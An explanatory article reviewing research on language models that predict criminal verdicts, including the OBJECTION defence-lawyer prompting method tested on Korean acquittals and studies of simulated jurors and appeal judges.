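Developers have tried to make up for the shortage of acquittals by writing fictional ones. For LJPIV, an earlier system, they rewrote real cases to make the defendant innocent. In one, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, then locks her in because he thinks she has fallen asleep. Jeong and Lee argue that a model can learn to acquit when it sees such implausible excuses, without learning anything about real innocence.

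The researchers collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean trial courts, 2,121 of them acquittals. In one case, a passenger punches a driver, the driver grapples with him, both fall, and the passenger dies of a head injury. LJPIV convicted 82.9 per cent of the defendants the courts had acquitted and cleared 50.1 per cent of those they had convicted. Because LJPIV found acquitted defendants guilty more often than convicted ones, its guilty verdicts were evidence of innocence.

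### Adding a defence lawyer

Jeong and Lee's own system, OBJECTION, needs no extra training. It asks a language model three questions in turn: whether the act fits the definition of the crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for their actions. After each answer, the same model is told to argue the other side as a defence lawyer and look for reasonable doubt. It then answers the question again, and an answer in the defendant's favour at any stage ends the case with an acquittal.

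In one case, a 76-year-old man stabbed the defendant after a gambling dispute. The defendant held him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes until the police came, and the man died. The model first judged this excessive because the danger had passed once the knife was gone. It accepted self-defence after it was given a defence argument that reinterpreted facts already in the file. The man was still struggling and making threats while he was held down, and the defendant had called the police twice.

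The table gives results on the Korean judgments for LJPIV and for four ways of using Qwen 2.5, a small open model.

| System | Wrongly convicted | Wrongly cleared | Likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LJPIV | 82.9% | 50.1% | 0.6 |
| Qwen, structured questions only | 84.5% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen, reviewing its own answers | 86.3% | 2.9% | 1.1 |
| Qwen, several answers debating | 43.0% | 5.3% | 2.2 |
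| Qwen with defence lawyer (OBJECTION) | 16.7% | 31.3% | 4.1 |

The defence lawyer gave by far the lowest rate of wrongful conviction. But if the two kinds of mistake count equally, the debate method was just as good at telling the two groups apart, since its error rates and OBJECTION's both average 24 per cent. The two methods differ mainly in which mistake they make more often.

The choice between OBJECTION and the debate method depends on the base rate of guilt. Jeong and Lee begin with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If 900 of every 1,000 defendants are guilty and the error rates stay the same, OBJECTION convicts 26 fewer innocent people than the debate method and clears 234 more guilty ones. That is about nine for each innocent person spared, which makes OBJECTION slightly better by the maxim. If 950 are guilty, the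 ratio rises to about 19 to one, and the debate method is better by that standard. The Korean test set can't settle the choice, because 62 per cent of its defendants were acquitted, far more than in the data that models usually learn from.

### Does the lawyer improve judgment or only shift it?

Jeong and Lee say that the lawyer moves the decision boundary and makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper". They base this on ELAM, a set of Chinese cases with invented acquittals, where removing the lawyer raised wrongful convictions from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent but cut wrongful acquittals from 21.6 to 2.0 per cent. The two error rates were closer with the lawyer, but their average was slightly higher. One would expect a lower prior of guilt or a higher threshold for conviction to have this effect.

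Their other results fit that description less well. On CAIL, another set with invented acquittals, the lawyer improved judgment, reducing wrongful convictions from 27.9 to 10.7 per cent and wrongful acquittals from 37.1 to 33.9 per cent. On the Korean cases, OBJECTION also did far better than mere leniency would. The version with only structured questions would have matched OBJECTION's rate of wrongful conviction if it had acquitted a random four in five of the people it convicted. But it would then have convicted only about 18 per cent of the guilty, compared with 69 per cent for OBJECTION.

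What the system had learned to recognise is less clear. A prosecutor's account often shows signs of self-defence, as in the gambling dispute, but may give no sign that proof was lacking. Yet wrongful convictions fell about equally in both kinds of case, from 86 to 17 per cent. Courts may write up convictions and acquittals differently, and a model could learn to detect that difference without understanding the defence. About 250 of the 404 wrongful acquittals look like slips, in which the model reasoned that the act was a crime but answered "no".

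The lawyer's effect also varied greatly between models. On the Korean cases, adding the lawyer to the structured questions only slightly reduced the share of acquitted defendants that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrongly convicted, from 59.7 to 58.5 per cent. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell from 76.8 to 62.0 per cent. For Llama 3.1, a small open model, it rose from 36.7 to 46.4 per cent, although the model also cleared far fewer guilty defendants.

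Small changes to the design mattered just as much. With a less combative lawyer, Qwen's rate of wrongful conviction on the Korean cases rose from 16.7 to 58.8 per cent. LJPIV, which had already learned to look for signs of innocence, cleared 99.6 per cent of the guilty defendants in ELAM when the original lawyer was added. Jeong and Lee present the lawyer's tone as a control for trading wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals. This control is crude because nobody can tell from the wording of the instructions what prior or threshold it amounts to. A developer would have to measure both error rates again for every model and change of wording.

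### Simulated jurors and judges

Simulated jurors seldom change their verdicts after a defendant makes a statement. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote 500 American criminal cases that were meant to be arguable, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models played jurors whose politics ranged from conservative to liberal. Each juror gave a verdict with and without a statement in which the defendant expressed remorse, claimed a justification or did both.

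The statement left between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. Wu compares this with research suggesting that most human jurors settle on a view soon after a trial opens. When the models changed their verdicts, 15 of the 20 became more severe on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harsher verdict in 13.7 per cent of cases and a more lenient one in 7.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes were split almost evenly, so they may be little more than random variation.

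This does not show that the models started by presuming guilt. An innocent defendant and a guilty one could both say they were frightened and sorry, so such a statement should change a careful juror's view only slightly. Some statements also include admissions, which are reasonable grounds for a harsher verdict. Because the cases are invented, there is also no correct verdict to compare the jurors' verdicts with.

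The effects of the jurors' profiles are better evidence about starting assumptions. Jurors were generally harsher towards defendants from backgrounds unlike their own and more lenient towards those who resembled them, and their politics strongly affected how severe they were. The facts of the case were the same, so the differences must come from the jurors' assumptions about people or from their thresholds. A lawyer who rehearses a case with such jurors is partly testing the profiles that someone wrote for them.

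The role a prompt assigns can introduce its own assumption. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, since superseded, a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant had already been found guilty, and the appeal turned on a point of law. An earlier decision supported the conviction in half the versions and reversal in the other half. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, and in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent supported reversal.

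Posner and Saran suspected that the model had learned that appeal courts usually uphold decisions. When they asked it how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. It seems to have answered with something like a base rate and ignored the details. That is a defensible way to forecast an appeal, but it worked poorly here, since only about 40 per cent of the real judges upheld the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction. It is a worse way to decide an appeal, because how often appeals succeed is irrelevant to what a statute means.

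GPT-4o was then asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling on it as a judge. It disagreed with the conviction much more often when the precedent supported reversal, so its reluctance to overturn the verdict came at least partly from being asked to act as a judge. But its answers as a scholar also depended on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had no legal relevance to the appeal.
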